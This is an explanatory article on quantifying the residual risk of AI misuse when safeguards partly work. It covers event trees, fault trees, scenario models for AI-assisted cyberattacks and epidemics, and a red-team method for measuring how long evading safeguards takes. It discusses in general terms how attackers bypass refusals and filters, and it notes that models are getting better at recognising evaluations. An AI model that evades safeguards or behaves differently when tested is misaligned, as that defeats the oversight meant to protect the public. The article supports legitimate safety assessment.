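# Estimating the risk that remains when safeguards against AI-driven harm only partly work

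## What residual risk is and how safeguards reduce it

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with safeguards in place. Engineers use the term for nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works, where precautions cannot remove all danger and somebody has to decide whether to accept what remains. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments that oversee them, now face the same decision. A person may use a system to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, or the system may act in ways its developer did not intend. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit such harm, and each stops only some of it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, limit access, and run AI agents in sealed-off computing environments called sandboxes.

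Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers first try to remove a hazard altogether. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, and a "risk owner" then accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. British regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop once the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this might apply to a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data is too large for developers to design that knowledge out completely, so they train the model on human ratings of its answers and, because that training is imperfect, add another method. The owner may also have to accept a side effect, since training on human ratings can make a model more likely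 to flatter users.

Inherent risk is the expected harm if no safeguard were in place. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff first assess what a model could do without mitigations. If it reaches a dangerous level of capability, they then assess the residual risk. The inherent risk remains useful because it estimates the harm if the safeguards failed completely. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, classifies a system by its inherent consequences and does not lower the class because a control exists.

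### The basic formula and an invented example

The simplest estimate of residual risk multiplies four quantities:

*residual risk = attempts per year × chance that every safeguard fails × chance that an unblocked attempt causes harm × size of the harm*

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same quantities: how often someone starts a chain of events, how likely the chain is to be completed, and how much harm follows. For harm that begins with a technical failure instead of an attacker, Srivastava multiplies the chance of the failure, the chance that it leads to harm despite the controls, and the expected severity. He uses this product only for harms that have a real numerical scale, such as money or hours of outage, and would assess reputational damage separately. Any such product also leaves out how the harm is spread across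 events. An average of 30 deaths a year could mean 30 accidents that each kill one person, or a 3% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a thousand, and many people would not treat those alike.

The second quantity depends on each safeguard's failure probability, the chance that it does not stop a harmful attempt that reaches it. That probability depends on what counts as one attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers who crafted inputs to get round a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, a single try would work about 7% of the time. Testers will therefore publish very different figures for the same defences depending on whether they count prompts or people who keep trying. If the first quantity counts people, the failure probability must also be measured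 per person, across all of that person's tries.

Here is an invented example, whose figures describe no real system. Suppose that people make 100 serious attempts a year to cause one kind of harm with an AI system's help, and that 5% of the attempts that nothing blocks succeed. The inherent risk is then 5 harmful events a year. Now add three safeguards: refusal training with a failure probability of 0.2, an output filter with 0.1, and account monitoring with 0.3. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006. Of the 100 attempts, 0.6 a year get through, and 5% of those succeed, which leaves a residual risk of 0.03 events a year, or one event in about 33 years. (Each event counts here as one unit of harm. Anyone who wants dollars or deaths can multiply by the average size of an event.)

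*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same multiplication rule for layered computer security and argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The rule is valid only if the failures are independent, which *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes as the special case of zero correlation.

An event tree lays out this calculation in chronological order. The analyst starts from an initiating event and draws a fork at every safeguard, with one branch for success, one for failure, and a probability on each. In the example, 100 attempts meet the refusal training, 20 get past it, 2 of those get past the filter, 0.6 get past the monitoring, and 0.03 end in harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear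 Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Drawing the tree makes it harder to miss that the filter's 0.1 failure probability has to describe attempts that have already got past the refusal training, which may well be the cleverer ones.

Chemical companies developed a quicker version of the calculation in the 1990s. In layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, analysts estimate how often the cause of one accident scenario arises and multiply that by the failure probability of each protective layer. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes it as a simplified tool that relies on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. A device or action counts as a layer only if it can stop the accident regardless of what started it and what the other layers do. King (2015), in *LOPA*, works through a case with three causes, which arise 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 times a year. The three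 protective layers have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and the probability that conditions allow the accident at all is 0.5. Multiplying each cause's frequency by all four probabilities and adding the results gives 0.00045 accidents a year, or roughly one every 2,200 years.

King wrote the paper mainly to warn that such figures easily produce a false sense of security. In one assessment he reviewed, the team had entered 0.1 as the probability that an operator's response to a high-temperature alarm would fail. The plant's manual listed checks on some valves and a flow, but no action that would stop the temperature rising. The operator had only a few minutes to act, and the accident could have killed up to 16 people. King thought 1.0 was a more reasonable figure, which means the response does not reduce the risk at all and raises the estimate tenfold wherever the team had relied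 on it.

### Attempts that go round the safeguards

King also enters 1.0 where a layer works but does not apply to a particular cause. This is a problem of coverage, the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard applies to. The clearest example in AI is a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are outside the developer's control. Google notes that releasing weights, or modifying them without authorisation, may let people remove any safeguard trained into a model or deployed with it. The developer's output filter and account monitoring, however good, do not apply to someone who runs a downloaded or stolen copy on a private computer.

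Suppose that in the example 5% of attempts bypass all three safeguards. The safeguards themselves are exactly as good as before.

| | Full coverage | 5% of attempts bypass all three |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts that bypass the safeguards | 0 | 5 |
| Attempts that meet all three and beat them | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Unblocked attempts in total | 0.6 | 5.57 |
| Harmful events per year | 0.03 | about 0.28 |

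Residual risk rises about ninefold, to about one event every three and a half years, and the bypass accounts for nine tenths of it. An assessor who tested the three safeguards thoroughly but didn't consider attempts that avoid them would have reported 0.03 events a year. Halving the share of attempts that bypass the safeguards would reduce the total risk more than adding a fourth safeguard would. Halving that share would lower the total by about 45%. A fourth independent safeguard that missed only 10% of the attempts reaching it would lower the total by about 9%, because attempts that don't bypass the safeguards account for only a tenth of the risk.

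A fault tree is good at exposing this sort of gap. The analyst starts with the unwanted outcome and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it, joining them with AND gates, where every input has to occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual on the method. In the example, an attempt gets through if the refusal training AND the filter AND the monitoring all fail, OR if the attacker bypasses them. Analysts call the smallest combinations that suffice "minimal cut sets". One of the two here needs three failures and the other needs only a bypass, so the analyst can see the weak point before estimating any probabilities.

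Both kinds of tree contain only what their makers thought of, so the total omits any route they missed, however many attackers use it. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify most failure modes beforehand. They consider this assumption a poor fit for large language models, which work in open-ended settings, have opaque decision logic, and can fail in ways that mask the error.

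General discussions of layered defences usually use the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason used to explain accidents in complex systems such as hospitals. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and harm follows when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Bengio and colleagues apply the model to AI safeguards, with slices for training, deployment controls, monitoring after deployment, and society's ability to absorb or recover from harm. They call all current techniques flawed but say that layering them can still offer much stronger protection.

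The Swiss cheese model works well enough as an argument for having several safeguards, but it fits deliberate misuse less well. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes Reason's account, in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance, whereas an attacker searches for holes that line up. The model also has no obvious place for an attempt that bypasses all the slices. People also interpret the model differently. Perneger surveyed 85 health-care quality professionals who said they knew it well, and their answers matched his interpretation about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. Although 89% saw that plugging a hole makes a system safer, only 32% said the same of adding a slice.

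### Marginal risk

Some people who do harm with an AI system would have managed it with a search engine or another company's model. Marginal risk is the risk one system adds, given the other systems and tools already available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their reasoning on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) offers a framework for assessing it, but notes that marginal risk alone cannot determine whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release.

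The answer depends heavily on the baseline, and Google uses two. Its threshold for dangerous help with weapons compares a model with a world that has no generative AI. Its decision about release can also take into account other public models. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, its own deployment probably adds little risk. That may be true, but five companies could each correctly make this argument about the other four, while the five models together left the public far worse off than if none had been released. A low marginal risk from each release is therefore compatible with a high total risk.

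### What kind of uncertainty, and which number

Even if every figure in the invented example were right, nobody could predict what would happen next year, because of chance variation, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. More data may improve the estimate of the odds, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains, but the variability remains. About 97 years in 100 pass without an event if the rate is 0.03 events a year, compared with about 76 if it is 0.28, so a single year without an event is very weak evidence about which rate is true.

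Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from lack of knowledge. The filter's real failure probability may be 0.05 or 0.2, and better testing could narrow that down. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that evaluators make this uncertainty explicit by giving a range, such as a 25% to 50% chance that a model gives false information, instead of a single figure of 40%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, partly because there is so little historical data. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the line between chance and lack of knowledge as the modeller's decision about where to stop refining the model. For example, whether an attack beats a filter can look like chance until someone notices that every successful attack used the same trick.

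Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Jackson and colleagues find this in work on catastrophic AI risk, where experts contest both the structure of the scenarios and the values that go into them. In the example, deep uncertainty would mean doubting that "100 attempts by people" is the right description of the danger. Widening the range around 100 would not account for that doubt, so some writers turn to decision rules that do not need a single agreed probability.

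Anyone who reports a residual risk has to say whether the figure is a best estimate, an upper bound or a lower bound. A best estimate is the value the assessor thinks most likely, or the average over the possibilities, and the bounds are values the risk should not rise above or fall below. These figures can differ widely. If each of the three failure probabilities could be half or double its stated value, the residual risk with full coverage could range from about 0.004 to 0.24 events a year around a best estimate of 0.03, because three twofold errors in the same direction multiply to an eightfold error. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval at each step, then run simulations that carry the whole spread through to the result.

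A developer who wants to show that a release is safe needs an upper bound on the residual risk. Srivastava proposes a cautious step toward one, which is to credit a safeguard only when tests have shown that it works under realistic failure. If nobody had tested the account monitoring in the example, its failure probability would be set to 1.0, and the residual risk with full coverage would be 0.1 instead of 0.03. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years also sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks, though only for the past. Critics of a release need a lower bound, which a known gap in coverage provides. With 5% of attempts bypassing all three safeguards, the residual risk cannot fall below 0.25 events a year, even if the safeguards stop every other attempt. All these bounds assume that the list of attempts and routes is complete.

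The arithmetic is simple, but turning tests of safeguards into estimates of residual risk is harder. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described developers as only beginning to explore how to do it. People disagree about how far to quantify the risk. Some would calculate it scenario by scenario, or at least estimate how much misuse a given safeguard prevents. Others distrust the numbers and prefer a structured argument, backed by evidence, that ends in a rating such as "low". Some expect partial safeguards to leave most of the danger in place, or to increase it by making people overconfident. Others think a safeguard that may not work can still be worth its downsides. And some would hedge instead of relying on an estimate, accepting a known loss now to limit the harm in scenarios whose probability nobody can reliably determine.

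## The case for calculating risk from scenarios

Most AI developers choose safeguards by testing what a model can do. If the model's score on a dangerous skill, such as writing malicious code, crosses a threshold, the developer adds the safeguards its policy lists for that threshold. Murray and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, object that these thresholds measure a source of risk, not the risk itself. The harm also depends on how many people would misuse the skill, whom they would attack, and what else could stop them. A developer may know that its filter blocks 90% of harmful requests without knowing whether that is enough, because the other 10% could lead to some stolen passwords or to an epidemic.

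The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A manufacturer can estimate the failure rate of its design, compare it with this limit, and add a backup system if the rate is too high. AI developers can't make a similar comparison for a safeguard without estimating the harm that gets past it.

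Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if a company predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, something in the estimate was wrong and people can look for the error. A developer who declines to estimate anything still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision depends on some view of how large the harm will be. Without numbers, outsiders have little chance of checking that view.

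### From a scenario to a yearly loss

SaferAI's method has six steps: choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators of what AI can do, estimate how AI changes the risk, and combine the results. For cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues list every combination of attacker type, target type and attack type, which comes to 560 in their example. They keep a few that are plausible, have been common in the past, and leave room for AI to help. Choosing scenarios this way favours familiar attacks, so it may miss a wholly new kind.

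They describe each scenario with four quantities:

*yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The chance of success takes the most work to estimate. The modellers split it into the steps an attacker has to complete, and estimate the chance of completing each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model. But two experts may imagine different ways of carrying out the same narrow step, and their combined estimates may then not correspond to any attack that could really happen.

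Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to cyberattacks and work through one baseline in full. In it, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in a public web application, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The researchers think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value.

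| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The estimated chance that an attempt succeeds is 6.4%. Multiplying the most likely values (10 × 200 × 0.064 × roughly $0.8 million) gives about $102 million a year.

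The figure of ten gangs depended heavily on judgement. The researchers started from about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware that others have developed. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 40% of the gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. The evidence on how many gangs both steal and encrypt data was poor. Several security firms reported data theft in more than 80% of ransomware cases, though some of those attacks may have involved no encryption. Raising the share of gangs assumed to do both from 40% to 80% would double the estimated loss.

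The next step is to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm that comes from using AI. Direct data on uplift hardly exist, so Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. For each quantity in the scenario, the researchers pick a benchmark task and ask what the value would be if this were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve and the gang had full access to the model. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Anyone can then estimate the risk from a new model using its test scores, without going back to the experts. Some quantities are only weakly related to the benchmark tasks used to estimate them. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation,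 so the researchers estimated AI's effect on ransom negotiations using Cybench, because it includes cryptography tasks.

### Asking experts and combining their answers

To get the answers, Murray and colleagues use structured expert elicitation, a procedure for turning specialists' judgement into numbers while limiting common biases. Nuclear engineers have long relied on it where accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. SaferAI follows a version called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and reasoning as a group. Each expert then revises their own answers, and the organisers combine them. For every quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the true value lies between the two extremes. Experts set their own confidence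 level because this reduces overconfidence.

The modellers fit a curve of possible values to the best guess and the two ends, which together make up a three-point estimate. The curve matters most when the best guess is much closer to one end than the other. Suppose the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. Under the PERT distribution, which Murray and colleagues use for quantities of this kind, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. Multiplying most likely values, as in the $102 million figure, therefore tends to understate the expected loss when the true values could be much further above the best guesses than below them.

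A Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves. The computer draws one value at random from each curve, multiplies the values, and records the result. It repeats this about 100,000 times, and the results show how likely each level of loss is, given what the experts believe. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so a draw never combines one expert's pessimism about attempts with another's optimism about damage.

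In the invented example, halving or doubling all three failure probabilities moved the residual risk from 0.03 events a year to 0.004 or 0.24. If each probability has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its stated value, and the errors are unrelated, a simulation gives a narrower range. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so 90% of draws fall between about 0.009 and 0.1 events a year. The average draw is about 0.04, because the overshoots add more than the undershoots take away. If all three probabilities were always wrong by the same factor, the 90% range would again be 0.004 to 0.24.

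### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The cyber study covers nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state stealing missile designs. The scenarios in between are data theft with bought passwords, theft and resale of login details, attacks that overwhelm a bank's website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power utilities.

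For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly loss without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, since a language model can write personalised emails and collect information about the victims. AI that could solve every task raised the expected losses further. In some scenarios the losses rose mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others because it made each attack more likely to work or more damaging. In October 2025 the best systems solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Models have improved so much since then that the estimates for AI that solves every task are probably the better guide to the present.

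The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The fall partly reflected an opinion that the AI tools of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. It was also partly an artefact, because the language models that supplied the estimates for these scenarios often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This removed high values from the simulation and lowered the average.

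Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, about 50 estimates in all, and then do a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

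In the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, in places more than ten times as large. The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, despite instructions that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

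Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low. The researchers suggest using their figures to compare risks and set priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

### A safeguard as a changed number

Murray and colleagues left AI safeguards out of the cyber study. They assumed that attackers have full use of the AI, because determined people can usually trick a closed model into helping or modify a downloaded model. To account for safeguards, they suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access to the relevant capabilities.

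That chance should multiply only the risk that AI adds, because an attacker whom the safeguards stop may go ahead without AI. Suppose in the invented example that all 100 people would make their attempt anyway, and that 1% would succeed without the AI system, compared with 5% with it. The expected number of harmful events a year is then

*100 × [g × 0.05 + (1 − g) × 0.01]*

where *g* is the share of people who get unrestricted help. If there are no safeguards, *g* is 1 and the result is 5 events. If there is no AI system, *g* is 0 and the result is 1. The three safeguards with full coverage bring *g* down to 0.006, so the AI system adds 0.024 events a year to the 1 that would happen regardless. If 5% of attempts bypass the safeguards, *g* is about 0.056 and the system adds 0.22. A regulator who would tolerate an extra 0.1 events a year could accept the system with full coverage and reject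 it with the gap. A capability threshold would give the same answer in both cases, since the model's abilities are the same. Finding a realistic value for *g* is a separate job, usually for red teams, the testers whom developers ask to attack their safeguards.

Safeguards can change the other quantities too. Banning accounts may reduce the number of attempts per person, and the target's own defences lower the chance of success at particular steps. In the ransomware baseline, an attacker has a 65% chance of moving through the company's network to the systems that matter, and good backup practices are one reason an attacker may fail. If better practices cut the attacker's chance of success at this step to 50%, the estimated loss would fall by almost a quarter, to under $80 million a year. Analysts can use the model to compare measures as different as better backups and a stricter AI filter.

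### Estimates for AI-enabled epidemics

Researchers have many past cases of ransomware to count but few of deliberate epidemics, so for epidemics they rely more on asking people to estimate the risk directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants then estimated how that chance would change if AI models reached certain capabilities and if companies or governments took certain precautions.

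The median expert estimated the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4%. If these estimates are right, the precautions would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. But DNA screening works outside the AI system, so a developer cannot tell from the combined figure how much of the reduction would come from its own safeguards. The 0.4% is also a forecast rather than a measurement of how well the precautions would work.

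*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a similar increase from a scenario. If AI raised the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that one person acting alone causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths if the epidemic happens. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. The two studies concern different events, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both, AI makes a small risk roughly five to seven times larger.

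Evidence since then is mixed. Leading models now far outscore expert virologists on a test of virology troubleshooting, so part of the condition behind the 1.5% no longer looks hypothetical. But in a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices run by the research organisation Active Site, access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks (Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

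The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares that result with what people had predicted. Superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also estimated that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, so they expect risk to rise less than laboratory skill. The trial gives no direct evidence about the much stronger models that companies have released since mid-2025.

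### Broad bands instead of precise figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) gives up some precision to gain coverage. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than selecting a few well-known attacks. They trace how each item could lead to harm and also work backwards from the harms. The list covers harm from an AI system's incompetence as well as from its skill.

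The assessors then assign each scenario a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band, and combine the two on a ten-level scale. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. A safeguard on the AI system would mostly lower the chance of misuse.

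The bands span orders of magnitude, which seems about right for a field where two sets of estimates can differ tenfold, but they are less useful for judging a single safeguard. With one band for 0.01 to 0.1 events a year and another for 0.1 to 1, the invented example would move up a band if 5% of attempts bypassed the safeguards, because the risk would rise from 0.03 to about 0.28. Halving the filter's failure probability would halve the risk but leave it in the same band, so the improvement would not show. Murray and colleagues add that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own approach has the opposite weakness, because they had to make each scenario so specific that the nine together don't add up to a total for cyber risk.

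### Few experts, and little harm to check against

Critics can fairly object that these numbers come from a handful of people who disagree. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, report that few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well enough to give meaningful estimates. Murray is a co-author of that paper, so some of these doubts come from the people who built the method. Experts who do give estimates can also make mistakes. In the cyber study, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

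The experts would disagree just as much if they wrote in words, but numbers let readers see where they disagree. In the cyber study, they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chances of success, which suggests that better data on attackers would help more than further debate about the steps. Jackson and colleagues also note that two models may give very different estimates of yearly losses and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. The ranking is enough to choose between safeguards, but not to show that the total loss is below a limit.

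Generalist forecasters may make up for some of the shortage. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Some people at the workshop doubted that this would carry over to something as technical as AI's contribution to one step of a cyberattack. They also doubted that language models could be a substitute. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI models to estimate the danger of AI models, especially as the models get better at recognising when they are being evaluated.

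People's estimates tend to converge when they share evidence. After participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up saw the laboratory results and each other's forecasts, their estimates fell into a notably narrower range. Some of that narrowing presumably came from learning, but people also drift towards the majority, and a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate.

The lack of outcomes is the more serious problem. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but the kinds of catastrophe these AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can validate such a model without outcomes to compare it with, and they recommend testing whatever parts can be tested.

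The ransomware baseline can be checked against actual payments. Its ten gangs would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all 3,000 or so people in the trade earned about as much per person, the total would be about $600 million. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million, which is reassuringly close. SaferAI's researchers also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent for checking, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that the reviewer would catch large errors, but weaker evidence that the other nine figures were right.

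Neither check covers uplift, the part that matters most for AI. Controlled trials can help, and Murray and colleagues would like to publish predictions before such trials begin. One of their models also predicts that once AI masters BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. The absence of such a rise would count against the model, but the cause of any rise would be hard to establish, because AI models, attackers and defenders would all have changed in the meantime.

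How much validation a model needs depends on its use. Workshop participants thought that many current models give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Such a model can help show that a safeguard is inadequate, provided its estimates are not too high, but it cannot help show that a safeguard is adequate.

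## The case for estimating how much misuse a safeguard prevents

Scenario models need a value for the share of people who get past an AI system's safeguards. Safeguards that a patient enough attacker can always get past may still keep that share well below 1, because evading them takes time and sometimes skill. On a monitored service, it also exposes the attacker to a ban or a report to the police. Some people who would go ahead with easy help will give up if the help is hard to get. A developer who knows how much effort evasion takes can try to estimate how many will give up.

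*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a hypothetical developer. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The developer offers an AI assistant online and keeps its weights private. Without safeguards, the assistant could help novices cause some kind of large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, such as a certain number of deaths a year.

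### Measuring the effort

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need along the way. Red-team testers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve relating the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

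The developer tests some safeguards separately. It doesn't ban testers' accounts, but tells them when they would have lost one and adds a penalty to their time. Actual bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for methods that would be illegal to try.

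The test needs a similar correction for patching. The hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks, so a real novice who found a weakness might get only a few useful answers before it was patched. A tester could use the same weakness to complete the whole set of requests in one sitting. So during the test, the developer also patches whenever a tester has fulfilled as many requests as a novice could use in a day.

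The developer adds the penalties to the testers' times, combines the curves and extrapolates them. Because the testers face the refusal training and the filters together, the developer doesn't have to assume that the two safeguards fail independently.

### From effort to harm

The "uplift model" turns this estimate of effort into an estimate of harm. It needs seven inputs, only one of which comes from testing the safeguards.

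| Input | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Harm per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success after a given time, without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success after a given time, with the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, informed by tests of what it can do |
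| Requests a novice makes per week with the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, informed by the same tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red team |

The expected harm per year is

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the harm per success, *p(t)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how attackers' persistence varies. The integral is the average chance of success across all of them. Safeguards change *p(t)* by making the same progress take longer. If a novice would normally need 10 weeks to make a certain number of requests and use the answers, and evading the safeguards for that many requests takes another 10, then the chance of success after 20 weeks with safeguards equals the chance after 10 weeks without them. The output is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm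 with no assistant at all.

Suppose that in the invented example, 50 of the 100 people who make an attempt each year give up within 10 weeks, 30 give up between 10 and 20 weeks, 10 give up between 20 and 30 weeks, and 10 continue for at least 30 weeks. The work takes 10 weeks with unrestricted AI help and 30 weeks without AI, and one in ten people who finish it succeed. As before, this gives 5 harmful events a year with unrestricted help and 1 without AI. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 10 weeks.

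| | Weeks of work | People who persist that long | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system without safeguards | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| AI system with safeguards | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| No AI system | 30 | 10 | 1 |

Of the 50 people who would have finished with unrestricted help, 30 give up. The AI system adds 1 event a year instead of 4, so the safeguards prevent three quarters of the added harm even though everyone who persists gets past them. If evasion took 20 weeks, the AI system would save no time and add no harm. Clymer and colleagues note that experts may not need a formal model when evasion plainly takes more time than the AI system saves.

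In the scenario formula, these safeguards have the same effect as giving 25% of people unrestricted help and blocking the rest. Multiplying the three failure probabilities gave 0.6%, which is far too low if those probabilities came from single prompts and attackers can keep trying.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false but that developers can choose them to err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. Tough safeguards might discourage some people from starting, while a more capable AI system might attract others who would not otherwise have tried. Another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. An arrest ends an attempt, so counting only time may understate the value of safeguards that expose attackers.

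### When safeguards weaken after release

Safeguards that work at release may fail later, when far more people are looking for weaknesses and some publish what they find. If one person spends ten weeks finding a weakness and publishes it, everyone else could exploit it without doing that work.

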